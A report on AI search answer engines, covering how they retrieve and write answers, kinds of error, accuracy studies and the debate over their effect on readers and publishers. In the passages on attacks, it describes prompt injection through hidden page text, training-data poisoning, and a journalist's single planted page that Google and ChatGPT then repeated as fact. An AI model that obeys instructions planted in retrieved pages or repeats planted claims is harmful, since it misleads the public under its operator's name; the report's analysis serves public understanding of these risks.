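# The risks of search engines that write answers: errors, citations and manipulation

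## How a search engine writes an answer

An answer engine is a search service that retrieves web pages and writes one answer from them. The most widely seen example is Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above the other results on some Google pages. ChatGPT search and Perplexity work in much the same way inside a chat. The older kind of search returns a ranked list of links, and the reader chooses among them. Both kinds draw on the same web, with its mistakes, jokes and sales pitches, and people manipulated rankings and believed bad pages long before search engines wrote answers. A wrong answer from an answer engine is therefore a sign that search has got worse only if the reader would have done better with the list.

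### The products and their users

The start-up Perplexity opened its service in December 2022. Microsoft followed in February 2023 with Bing Chat, which connected an OpenAI model to the index of the Bing search engine, and Google opened a chatbot called Bard a month later. Bing Chat is now called Copilot, and Bard is called Gemini. People had to go to these services on purpose, but in May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to ordinary searchers across the United States. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT that October. In 2025 Google launched AI Mode, a version of its search page that answers in conversation. AI Mode was running in the United States and India at the time of Google's *Q2 earnings call* in July 2025, and it went worldwide in October.

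Google's two products, AI Overviews and AI Mode, are now hard to tell apart. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), described them as one search experience and said AI Mode had more than 1 billion monthly users. AI Overviews had 2 billion monthly users in mid-2025 and now have more than 2.5 billion, according to a later Google figure in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That number presumably includes everyone shown an overview above their results, whether or not they wanted one.

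ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in the autumn of 2026. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product at OpenAI, said in November that its search-like queries had reached about a fifth of Google's volume. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him as counting a search every time a user's question sends ChatGPT to the web. The Google figure is the weak part of the comparison. The Free Press Journal, in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, noted that OpenAI had not given the figure's source, period or region, and that the analytics firm Ahrefs had estimated ChatGPT's share at about 12% from mid-2025 data. A fifth is plausible given how fast ChatGPT has grown since then, but the estimate is OpenAI's own. Google doesn't seem to be shrinking. Pichai told investors in October that search queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in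 five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

### From question to answer

In May 2024, a Google AI Overview advised people whose cheese slides off their pizza to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" (Fortune, 2024). The advice came from a joke in an old Reddit discussion. Google's post on the episode, *AI Overviews*, attributes the error to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums" but doesn't explain how the joke became an answer. The general design is publicly known, however. It is called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search comes first and a language model then writes an answer from the results.

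A search engine first decides whether to write an answer at all. Google does not publish its criteria, so Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied them from outside in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in the spring of 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending queries from a location in Virginia and recorded which ones produced an overview. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all queries, 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Politically sensitive topics had markedly lower rates. The percentages imply that only about 8% of the queries were questions, so the overall rate depends heavily on what was trending. Someone who usually types full questions will see overviews far more often.

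ChatGPT always writes an answer, so the choice is whether it searches the web first. Fry's examples of questions that trigger a search were those about people, places, finance and health, where users need current facts. Definitions and simple instructions do not count as searches, according to *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a report from The Verge. Google may show an overview for a question that should not have one, even if the question looks safe, as a household question about pizza would have. ChatGPT may answer from what its model learned in training when the facts have since changed.

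A model then rewrites the query, because the words a person types often make a poor search. It corrects spelling, works out from earlier in the chat what "it" refers to, and may split a long question into several searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". Longer questions give the model more to rewrite, and Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones. A rewrite can lose a condition that mattered, so that someone who asks about taking a painkiller during pregnancy gets a correct answer about the painkiller in general. It can also preserve a false premise. "How many rocks should I eat?", another query that became famous in May 2024, presupposes that some number is right. The pizza question is short and plain, so rewriting probably didn't distort it.

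In the retrieval step, the engine finds pages or passages to give the model. Google uses its existing index and ranking systems to do this. According to The Verge, as relayed by 凤凰网, ChatGPT probably relies largely on Bing, alongside OpenAI's own index. Microsoft's chief executive put Bing's share of the search market at about 3% in 2023, so an index that few people use directly may supply much of what ChatGPT's users read.

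Google draws some of the pages for its overviews from outside its top search results. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query, and they conclude that Google selects these sources by a mechanism separate from its ranking. Rewritten queries could produce the same pattern, since a page may rank well for a sub-question and badly for the words the user typed. A reader who looks for an overview's sources in the results below it will often not find them there.

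A search engine can retrieve only what people have published. A data void is a subject with few reliable pages, so the engine retrieves whatever is there. The rocks question was an example. Google explained that practically nobody had asked it before and hardly any page treated it seriously, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject. An overview then appeared with a link to that company's website. Sellers also have an interest in what gets retrieved, and generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or altering web content so that answer engines mention or cite it more.

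The pizza case is arguably more worrying than the rocks, because the web is full of serious advice about pizza, so a data void can't explain it. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* traces some of that week's odd answers to decade-old comments meant as spoofs. One of them most likely got through because it addressed the exact problem, cheese sliding off pizza, in the sort of words a person with that problem would use.

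The engine then selects passages. In a typical system, software cuts each page into short pieces, converts each piece and the query into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the pieces whose numbers are closest to the query's. This measures relevance, so a false passage can still be selected. The glue comment was an excellent match because it gave an ingredient, an amount and a purpose. Cutting up the page also removes context, such as the heading, the date, the username and any replies that show a comment was a joke.

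The model then receives the question, the passages and some instructions from the company, and writes the answer a word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of all the text so far. The company instructs it to keep to the passages, but nothing in this procedure prevents it from filling gaps with material from its training. That can include material somebody published so that models would learn from it, which is called training-data poisoning. The model also receives the passages in the same stream of text as the instructions, so it may treat text on a page or in a link as a command, which is called prompt injection. Finally, it writes in the same calm, competent tone whether its source is a hospital leaflet or a forum joke, which is how a joke about glue came to be presented as a cooking tip.

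The final step is adding citations. Some systems have the model put a marker beside each sentence as it writes, while others match the finished sentences to passages afterwards. The aim is grounding, which means tying an answer's text to retrieved pages so that a reader can trace each claim to one of them. Grounding fails when a claim is unsupported, meaning that the page cited for it is real but does not back it, whether or not the claim is true. It also fails when a citation is fabricated, meaning that it leads to a page, article or address that doesn't exist. This can happen when the model composes a reference itself instead of copying one from the retrieved material.

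The glue advice involved neither failure, because it came from a real page that contained it. Grounding ties a claim to a source but does not ensure that the source is reliable.

Google's fixes fit that diagnosis. The company reported more than a dozen technical changes and described a handful. Some affected when the engine writes an overview. Google improved its detection of nonsensical queries and tightened limits on overviews for health questions and for other queries where they had not helped. Other changes affected which material the engine uses, by restricting satire, as well as user-generated content where it might mislead. None of the changes described concerned how the model turns passages into prose. Google also warned that many of the screenshots then circulating were fake, including ones about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, so the public record of that week is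 worse than what the engine produced.

### Four kinds of error

A wrong answer can arise in at least four ways. The remedies differ, and a test that detects one kind of error may miss another.

The advice to put glue on pizza came from a bad source that the model repeated accurately. A reader who opens the page will find the same advice, and can spot the mistake only by judging whether the page is reliable. More accurate summarising would not have helped. Preventing this kind of error, if it is possible, requires better retrieval and selection of sources, or a model that can recognise and reject bad ones.

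An answer can also be wrong when its source is reliable. In May 2024, an AI Overview stated that Barack Obama had been a Muslim president. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the overview cited a chapter in a scholarly book, which discussed this belief as a false theory. The error arose in the writing of the answer, perhaps partly because a passage was cut too short. Google conceded that overviews had misinterpreted the language of web pages "in a small number of cases". Readers can catch this kind of error if they open the source and read as far as the relevant paragraph.

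The engine can also merge facts about two different things. If a surgeon and a convicted fraudster share a name, the engine may retrieve a page about each. Once the passages are separated from their pages, little may remain to show that they concern different people, and the model can write a single biography of a surgeon with a fraud conviction. This error is hard to catch because each sentence may have an accurate page behind it, so a reader who checks the citations one at a time could find nothing wrong. It also harms the person it misdescribes, and a court in Munich has already ruled in a case that involved merged facts.

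The remaining possibility is that the model filled a gap with a plausible claim that comes from no source. People usually call this hallucination. Google maintained in 2024 that AI Overviews generally do not hallucinate, because the system shows only information that top web results support. The company wrote that when overviews go wrong, the usual reasons are a misread query, a misread nuance of language or a shortage of good pages. That list covers bad sources and misreadings but does not obviously cover merged or invented claims.

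The 2026 measurements suggest that it was too short. Xu and colleagues found no support on the cited pages for 11.0% of the claims they checked, although that figure mixes misreadings with claims the pages never addressed, and some of the claims may be true. Their test compares an answer with its sources, so it would pass a false claim that the cited page supports, such as the glue advice. A test that compares answers with the truth would catch that error but would pass a true statement with a useless citation, so neither test can replace the other. Xu and colleagues also report that the quality of the sources and the fidelity of the claims were largely independent, so an engine restricted to excellent pages could still misread them.

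### What the reader of a list decides

A reader who types the same pizza question into a search engine that returns ranked links sees perhaps ten entries, each with the name of a site, a title, a line or two of text and often a date. One entry is recognizably a forum, and others are recipe sites or cooking magazines. The reader has some idea of who wrote each page and how long ago before opening any of them, and after opening two or three will notice that only one mentions glue.

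Disagreement between pages may be the most valuable thing a reader can notice in a list of results. A person who knows nothing about a subject can't easily judge a single page about it, but can see when one page contradicts the rest. An answer engine has to deal with the disagreement before the text appears. It can report the conflict, side with one page or blend the two, and unless it reports the conflict, a reader who sees only the finished paragraph can't tell there was one. The engine also chooses which publishers to rely on, how old a page may be and how much certainty the wording conveys. With ranked links, as Xu and colleagues put it, Google chose what to surface and users chose what to read and whom to trust.

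As a test, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, put up a page on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and both Google and ChatGPT repeated the claim. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he remarks that someone who visits the page can see whose website it is and may suspect bias. When the claim appears in a written answer, readers get it from the company that runs the engine.

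A list of search results was never neutral either, since the engine chose the order. For years before 2024, Google had also placed extracts from web pages, called featured snippets, above its results, and it judged AI Overviews to be about as accurate as these. The engine may also pick better publishers than a hurried reader would. Xu and colleagues found that the domains cited in overviews were more credible on average than those on the first page of results for the same queries. Earlier work by Aral and colleagues found the opposite using a coarser measure of credibility, so the question isn't settled.

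How much a reader loses when a paragraph replaces the list of links also depends on how they used the list. Someone who always opened and believed the top result already relied on the ranking for most of these decisions, and may lose little. The loss is greater for people who compared pages and for anyone asking a question on which the pages disagree.

Readers can still make these decisions themselves by opening the links beside a written answer, but many searches are zero-click searches, which end without the reader opening any result. Kendra Pierre-Louis, who interviewed Germain for Scientific American, said that even when she follows the links in an AI summary, she often can't find the passage it came from.

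## The main views on written search answers

### Search as more than getting an answer

In May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) proposed that search engines should answer questions the way an expert would. All four authors worked at Google Research. They argued that people with a question would rather ask someone who knows, but search engines give them a list of documents to read. They saw ranking as a symptom of this problem, because an engine has to rank possible answers when it leaves the reader to choose among them, which puts "a rather significant cognitive burden" on the reader. They wanted answers as good as a human expert's, whether or not the system understood anything.

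The 2021 paper "Rethinking Search" called the language models of the time dilettantes. These models had learned which words go together but not which documents contained them, so they couldn't point to a source. The paper proposed training one model on words and documents together, so that it could produce a document's identifier as readily as a word and would need no separate index. Its example was a query about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returned documents with extracts, while a language model returned a smooth paragraph with no indication of how authoritative it was. The proposed system would set out the evidence on both sides and give references, much as a good Wikipedia article does.

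Metzler and colleagues wanted answers to draw on authoritative sources, show where the information came from, avoid bias, cover several perspectives and use plain language. They wrote that even measuring such quality was a hard research problem. They also warned that models make things up, and that this would have to be fixed before people could trust a model as they trust an expert. A footnote describes the paper as a research proposal, not a plan for any Google product.

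The companies kept the index, so the public got the experience the paper described without most of its design. Some early criticism is therefore less relevant now. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, discussed the proposal alongside an example of a model giving the wrong year for Stanford's founding. An engine that retrieves the university's history page is much less likely to make that mistake.

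The best-known reply was *Situating Search* (2022), by Chirag Shah, an information scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, both at the University of Washington. They raised two objections. The first, a technical one, was that a model trained to predict words never has access to their meaning, so expecting it to reason is a category error. This objection has held up poorly, since models now handle arithmetic and long chains of reasoning far better than the paper allowed for. Shah and Bender considered their second objection more important, and it would apply even to a very capable model.

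One objection to written answers is that people search for different reasons. Shah and Bender use an existing division of search into looking things up, learning and investigating. They accept that a written answer can serve for simple lookups, such as the height of Mount Fuji. Written answers work less well when the searcher doesn't yet know what there is to find. Someone who asks "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" could get help from state and local governments or from religious or secular charities, but the matching pages also include predatory organisations. A list of results shows this range, whereas a written answer may blend a few sources and leave out the rest, so the person never finds out what kinds of help exist. Mattress buyers face a milder version of this problem, because people work out what they want in a mattress partly by browsing.

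Bender also had in mind a real case, in which a friend of hers sat through a long hold to reach an advice nurse who couldn't help because the friend was on the wrong medical plan. Bender told the University of Washington (2022) that a person might have asked about the plan first, and that a page of links would have made the different plans easy to see. The paper adds that many web pages tell "you" to call at any hour, but only the context shows which patients "you" refers to. A written answer could therefore give a genuine, correctly cited phone number that is useless to the person asking. A chat engine can now ask about insurance before it answers, which would meet much of this objection if it did so reliably.

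Shah and Bender also worry, more broadly, that a reader who gets one fluent answer loses the "toe-holds" for questioning it. Someone looking at a list of results can at least ask where they came from and what is missing. They also don't think it is enough for an engine to mention that opinions differ. Unless the reader can see who holds each opinion and how well supported it is, a fringe claim may look like one side of an even dispute.

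Shah and Bender's *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024) defends what they call friction, a small amount of effort that gives people a chance to question a result or rethink what they asked. They expect an appealing summary to discourage readers from opening its sources, even when the links are right there. One of their examples is a Google extract from October 2021 about what to do after someone has a seizure. The original University of Utah page listed things to avoid, but Google's extract kept the list and dropped the words "Do not". The extract was a featured snippet, so the danger of taking advice out of context is older than AI Overviews. When Google launched the overviews, Shah's *Are We Ok With "Overviews" For Our Information Needs?* (2024) returned to the argument of the 2022 paper.

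Both authors also criticise existing ranked-link search engines for placing misinformation beside credible sources and repeating prejudice as if it were fact. They would prefer a set of tools for different kinds of searching, with sources shown prominently and less commercial influence.

Their case is weaker on how much ordinary people gain from a list of links. Their own 2024 review includes a study of 89 adults in which a conversational agent helped people search for clinical trials. Among those who struggled with health information, 33% found a suitable trial with the agent's help, and none did with an ordinary search engine alone. The agent guided their searches, so this is not quite a test of written answers. Still, it suggests that the people who have the most trouble judging sources may get the least out of a list of links.

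### The companies' case for written answers

OpenAI and Google argue that written answers save people time. Fortune (2024) reported that when ChatGPT search launched, Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships, complained that finding an answer online "takes multiple searches and you have to go through a bunch of links". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) offered quick answers with links to sources, which people would previously have needed a search engine to get. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said in an interview quoted by PPC Land that people leave much of their curiosity unexplored because they expect searching to be too difficult or slow. If she is right, people would often not search at all without written answers.

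The companies can also point to accuracy. The start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews for the New York Times with 4,326 searches in each of two rounds, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer model. Google called the study flawed, partly because the questions did not resemble real searches. They came from a benchmark of deliberately tricky questions, each of which at least one model had answered wrongly. Accuracy on everyday questions could well be higher.

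Google made much the same complaint in July 2026, when the nonprofit Common Sense Media called its AI search features an "unacceptable risk" for children. McNeal (2026), in *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*, quotes the company calling the test queries "ambiguous and contrived". The objection is reasonable, but Google could answer it best by publishing error rates for a sample of real queries. Google gave no error rate when it compared overviews with featured snippets in 2024. It did report content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with overviews, but that figure covers harmful or obscene material, not ordinary wrong answers.

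The companies also defend written answers by pointing to their safeguards. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google says it requires stronger sources for questions about subjects such as health and money, and tries to show overviews only where it has high confidence in the answer. It also trains the AI Mode model by rewarding statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supports. Google acknowledges in the same document that AI Mode may sometimes state a falsehood with confidence or treat two unlike things as equivalent. AI Mode may also give different answers to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", a problem that Google says ordinary search has too.

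The companies' strongest argument is that written answers should be compared with what people would otherwise have read. Web pages contain errors, and hurried readers pick bad pages. An engine that gets 9% of hard questions wrong could easily do better than a person who believes the first result. The Decoder notes, however, that Oumi's study did not test this, so the 91% accuracy rate is not evidence that readers are better off.

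As further evidence, Google says that people who use overviews search more and are more satisfied. But a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite, found no improvement in users' reported satisfaction. The increase in searching is ambiguous, since people search again both when they are curious and when the first answer didn't help.

### Attack as the main danger

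Security researchers tend to see an answer engine as a program that reads text written by strangers and then answers the public under a large company's name. An average accuracy of 91% does not reassure them much, because it comes from questions whose answers nobody was trying to corrupt, and an attacker can choose which question to target.

They argue that an attacker now gets a greater reward for less work. In a list of ranked links, a seller who pushed a page up to fourth place still had competitors above and below it. If an answer engine adopts the seller's claim, it may be the only claim that readers see. An answer engine adopted Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking from a single page.

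Getting to the top of a list for a popular search usually takes time and money, but a manipulator may need only one passage that closely matches the question to influence a written answer. The page may not have to rank well, since overviews often cite sites from outside the first page of results. Rare questions should be the easiest to target, because few other pages compete for them. A page can also carry hidden instructions for the model. Website owners have long used hidden text to raise their own pages in the rankings, but that text could never rewrite the other results. An attacker can also keep asking the engine the question and editing the page until the answer changes.

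Checking one page against another helps only if the pages are independent. Shah and Bender describe how the author Jane Friedman found books for sale on Amazon under her name that she had not written and that were probably written by AI. The books then appeared on her profile on Goodreads, a site for readers, so a search engine looking for a second source would have found one that repeated the false attribution.

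Several things may make written answers harder to manipulate. Google has fought spam for more than 20 years and says it applies the same defences to overviews, along with some made specially for them. An engine can also compare more pages than a person would. The same search can produce a different answer seconds later, so a manipulation that works once may not work for the next reader. But Google concedes that when most of the material on a topic favours one view, AI Mode may reflect that imbalance. On an obscure topic, a determined manipulator could write most of the material.

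### The supply of reliable pages

Even an accurate engine that nobody attacks may reduce the supply of material it depends on. *AI and the Collapse of the www*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, models how this could happen. Visits to a website help pay for its pages and help show which ones are good, but an engine that answers the question itself diverts some of those visits. The company benefits from the answer today but bears only part of the loss if publishers later stop producing, so it sends them too few visitors. In the model, the supply of information that is expensive to produce can then fall below the level at which it sustains itself, even if all the content is truthful, the answers are accurate and users behave rationally.

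The decline can also reinforce itself: with fewer visits to learn from, ordinary search gets worse, and more people turn to AI answers. *AI and the Collapse of the www* proposes royalties to make up for the lost visitors, extra payment for especially important topics, and audits of where information comes from. Its theoretical model shows that a collapse is possible, but how likely one is depends on how many visits the engines divert.

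The available figures suggest that sites lose many visits because of overviews. Agarwal and Sen's experiment found that overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and another study that Xu and colleagues cite estimated a fall of about 15% in traffic to English Wikipedia articles. The music site Stereogum blamed overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and a travel blog, The Planet D, shut down after its traffic fell by 90%. These two cases may have other causes. Advertising matters to many of the sites involved, as Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least half of the pages that overviews cited. Google still showed its own ads beside the overviews.

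Google disputes the reported decline in clicks to websites. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) wrote that total clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year and that visits in which people did not quickly turn back had risen slightly, but she published no underlying numbers. In a 2026 interview, summarised in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she said that AI mostly removes visits in which someone grabs a fact and leaves.

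Reid and the researchers could both be right. If people search more, total clicks can hold steady even though searches with an overview lead to fewer clicks on average. Publishers would still have a grievance, because short visits can earn advertising money too. Reid also acknowledged that traffic was moving between sites, with forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand posts among those gaining it. Some of that material is good, but the glue joke also came from a forum.

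Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* says the web is in "managed decline", with one company largely deciding how fast visits to websites fall. OpenAI invited suggestions for sending traffic back to sources when it gave ChatGPT its first web features, but The Decoder thinks the company became less concerned about this as its search product grew.

A shortage of good pages on a topic already causes errors, as the question about eating rocks showed, and fewer paid writers would presumably mean more of these data voids. Fake content can fill them. In August 2023 Bender shared a picture of a baby peacock that turned out to be synthetic. When she searched for what the chicks really look like, that picture and others like it were prominent in Google's image results. Google responds to data voids by showing fewer overviews on such searches. This spares readers a confident summary of poor pages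 but still leaves them with links to those pages.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about measurable facts. The most basic is how written answers compare with what people would have done without them. A fair test would give similar people the same questions, show written answers to only some of the people, and record what each one ended up believing. A good result would strongly support the companies' case, but Shah and Bender would also want to know whether people had learned enough to judge the next answer. The result wouldn't reassure a security researcher unless attackers had targeted some of the questions.

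Another dispute is whether citations are reliable, which matters because the companies offer links as the remedy for mistakes. Oumi found that as accuracy rose, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Readers could not have fully confirmed those answers from the links.

Good citations directly help only the readers who open them. Reid says people skip the links for something like the date of the next full moon and click through when a subject deserves more attention. Shah and Bender expect a polished summary to discourage people from checking even when it matters, though they acknowledge that this needs user studies. Whether readers click also affects publishers, who lose a visit whenever a reader is content with the summary, however accurate it is.

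It is also unclear how much effort it takes to manipulate a written answer, compared with moving a page up a ranked list for the same question. Germain's test shows that one obscure answer was easy to change. That is little evidence of how easy it would be to change answers about medicines or mortgages, where many established pages compete and a fraudster has far more to gain.

The last dispute is over who should bear the burden when an answer is wrong or a publisher loses its readers. Measurement can inform this dispute but can't settle it. Google puts a notice on its AI answers that they may include mistakes, which leaves much of the checking to the reader. But a person defamed by an answer neither saw that notice nor chose to rely on the engine. A German court has held Google liable for false overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Royalties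 would likewise shift some of the publishers' losses onto the companies. Either liability or royalties would make written answers more expensive to provide, and a company might respond by improving them or by showing fewer. People who think the answers are a net gain will see showing fewer as a loss, while Shah and Bender would probably welcome some of the reduction.

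## How often the answers are wrong

### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

The best-known accuracy figures for Google's AI Overviews come from a test Oumi ran for the New York Times. The Times reported the results in April 2026, in an article that The Star also published as *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). The overviews answered 85% of Oumi's 4,326 questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3.

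The questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark made by OpenAI. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built it. Each question has one short answer that shouldn't change over time, such as the name of the person who won an engineering award in 2010. The question writers screened out easy questions by trying each one on four OpenAI models. A second person then answered each remaining question independently, and the team dropped it if the two answers differed.

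Oumi automated the rest with software that typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages its links pointed to. One AI model compared the overview with the benchmark's answer, and another checked each of the overview's claims against the linked passages. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it added a false detail that wasn't asked for. Oumi left out overviews whose linked passages it couldn't find, so the percentages are based on fewer than 4,326 overviews.

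Some of the mistakes were misreadings of good sources. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him among 165 inductees, but the overview said there was no record of his induction. Other mistakes came from poor sources. An overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987, a year late. Its three links were to a Facebook post that didn't give the opening date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987.

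As accuracy improved, the share of correct answers that the links didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Only 39% of all the February overviews were both correct and fully supported. The test is strict because one unsupported remark fails a whole overview. Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims. It also couldn't know what other text Google's model had used, so some of the claims it found no support for may have come from another part of the same page.

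Oumi sells tools for building checking models like the one it used, and it tested that model by hand on only 25 accurate overviews. Google's spokesperson objected instead to the questions, saying that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions differ from real searches.

The first objection has some force. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. Faulty questions could therefore explain up to a third of the 9% error rate. Google researchers found more problems when they made a cleaner version, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). At one stage they had 1,218 questions and removed 145 of them (12%) because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. That figure probably overstates the problem in the full benchmark, because they had favoured questions that three leading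 models all got wrong, and these are especially likely to include questions with a wrong official answer. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three points of each other. Bad questions are also unlikely to explain the improvement from 85% to 91%, since Oumi used the same questions both times.

Google is right that these are not typical searches. SimpleQA has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example. It is meant to test what a model remembers without searching, and an engine that can search has a much easier task. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time.

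A person with a list of links would also have an easier task, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions and a patient reader could probably have looked most of them up. Ordinary readers might not have scored above 91%, but in at least one case the links were better than the overview. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. He read in the overview that there were no credible reports that Hogan was dead, and directly below it was a Daily Mail headline about Hogan's death.

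### Wrong answers per hour

The New York Times article included an estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make about 51 million of those answers wrong. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, which is far from true.

The estimated number of wrong answers a day depends heavily on the share of searches that show an AI Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed half, which gives 616 million. The Pew Research Center put the share at 18%, and Xu and colleagues put it at 13.7%.

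| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong answers per hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million |
| 50% (Chandler) | 26 million |
| 18% (Pew Research Center) | 9 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues) | 7 million |

All of these numbers are estimates that apply an error rate from trivia questions, chosen because a model had got them wrong, to everything people ask Google. Many real questions are easier. If only 2% of overviews were wrong, the estimate in the 18% row would fall from 9 million to about 2 million. Other real questions have no single short answer, and SimpleQA results give little idea of how well an overview would answer them. For example, someone who asks whether to worry about a symptom can get a reply that is accurate but leaves out the most important information.

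In the totals, a wrong date for a museum also counts the same as a wrong dose of a medicine, and answers that nobody read or believed are included. Google still probably shows millions of wrong answers a day, even under assumptions that favor the company.

### Questions about the news

The largest study of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences and included "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 of the answers.

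The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing links and links to pages that didn't support the claim. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%, and 14% lacked context that a reader needed. Gemini did much worse than the others overall, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The four assistants had similar rates of significant inaccuracy, between 18% and 22%.

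People who quote the 45% figure as an ordinary error rate therefore overstate the share of answers with serious inaccuracies by more than a factor of two. The study's design may also have affected the results. The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome because they were judging how companies used their own journalism. They also began each question by asking the assistant to use their reporting where possible, which most users wouldn't do and which may have made sourcing harder. Radio France's request, for instance, led Gemini to answer a question about Elon Musk using one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes.

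Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. At the end of May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. A Copilot answer about bird flu described a vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

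In a smaller BBC study in December 2024, 51% of answers had significant problems, compared with 37% in the BBC's part of the 2025 study. The share with significant inaccuracies fell less, from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first study. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU's members looked for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis after the 2025 study. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still campaigning with the 2025 figures in July 2026, and those figures describe models that the companies have since replaced.

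Newer models did much better in a different kind of test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, which were published in six languages over two weeks in February 2026. The models usually got the questions within a day of publication. Four models got more than 90% right, and the best got 95.6%. GPT-5 got 85%. These results are close to a best case, because the questions came with answer options and the BBC is unusually easy for a search engine to find. In a smaller test without the options, the best models' scores fell by 11% to 13%.

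More than 70% of the models' errors came from finding the wrong page or no useful page. When they found the right page, they almost always answered correctly. Poor retrieval also explains why accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details.

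Suzgun and colleagues then changed a detail in some questions to make the premise false, as a user with a poor memory might. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on questions with true premises scored 19% to 70% on these. The worst model treated the false detail as true 64% of the time. These figures may be more relevant than the 95% to someone who has half-heard a news story.

Another 2026 study produced a figure closer to the broadcasters'. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This figure conflicts less with the 95% than it seems to, because Suzgun and colleagues scored one fact per question, while Forum AI searched whole answers for any mistake. If an answer makes ten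 claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. Accuracy per fact is more useful to readers who want a single fact, and the error rate for whole answers is more useful to those who will rely on everything in the answer.

### The same questions with ranked links

Few of these studies show whether people would have done better with a list of links. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is an exception. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" when Russia had shelled it. In July 2026 they put the questions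 to six chatbots and four search engines.

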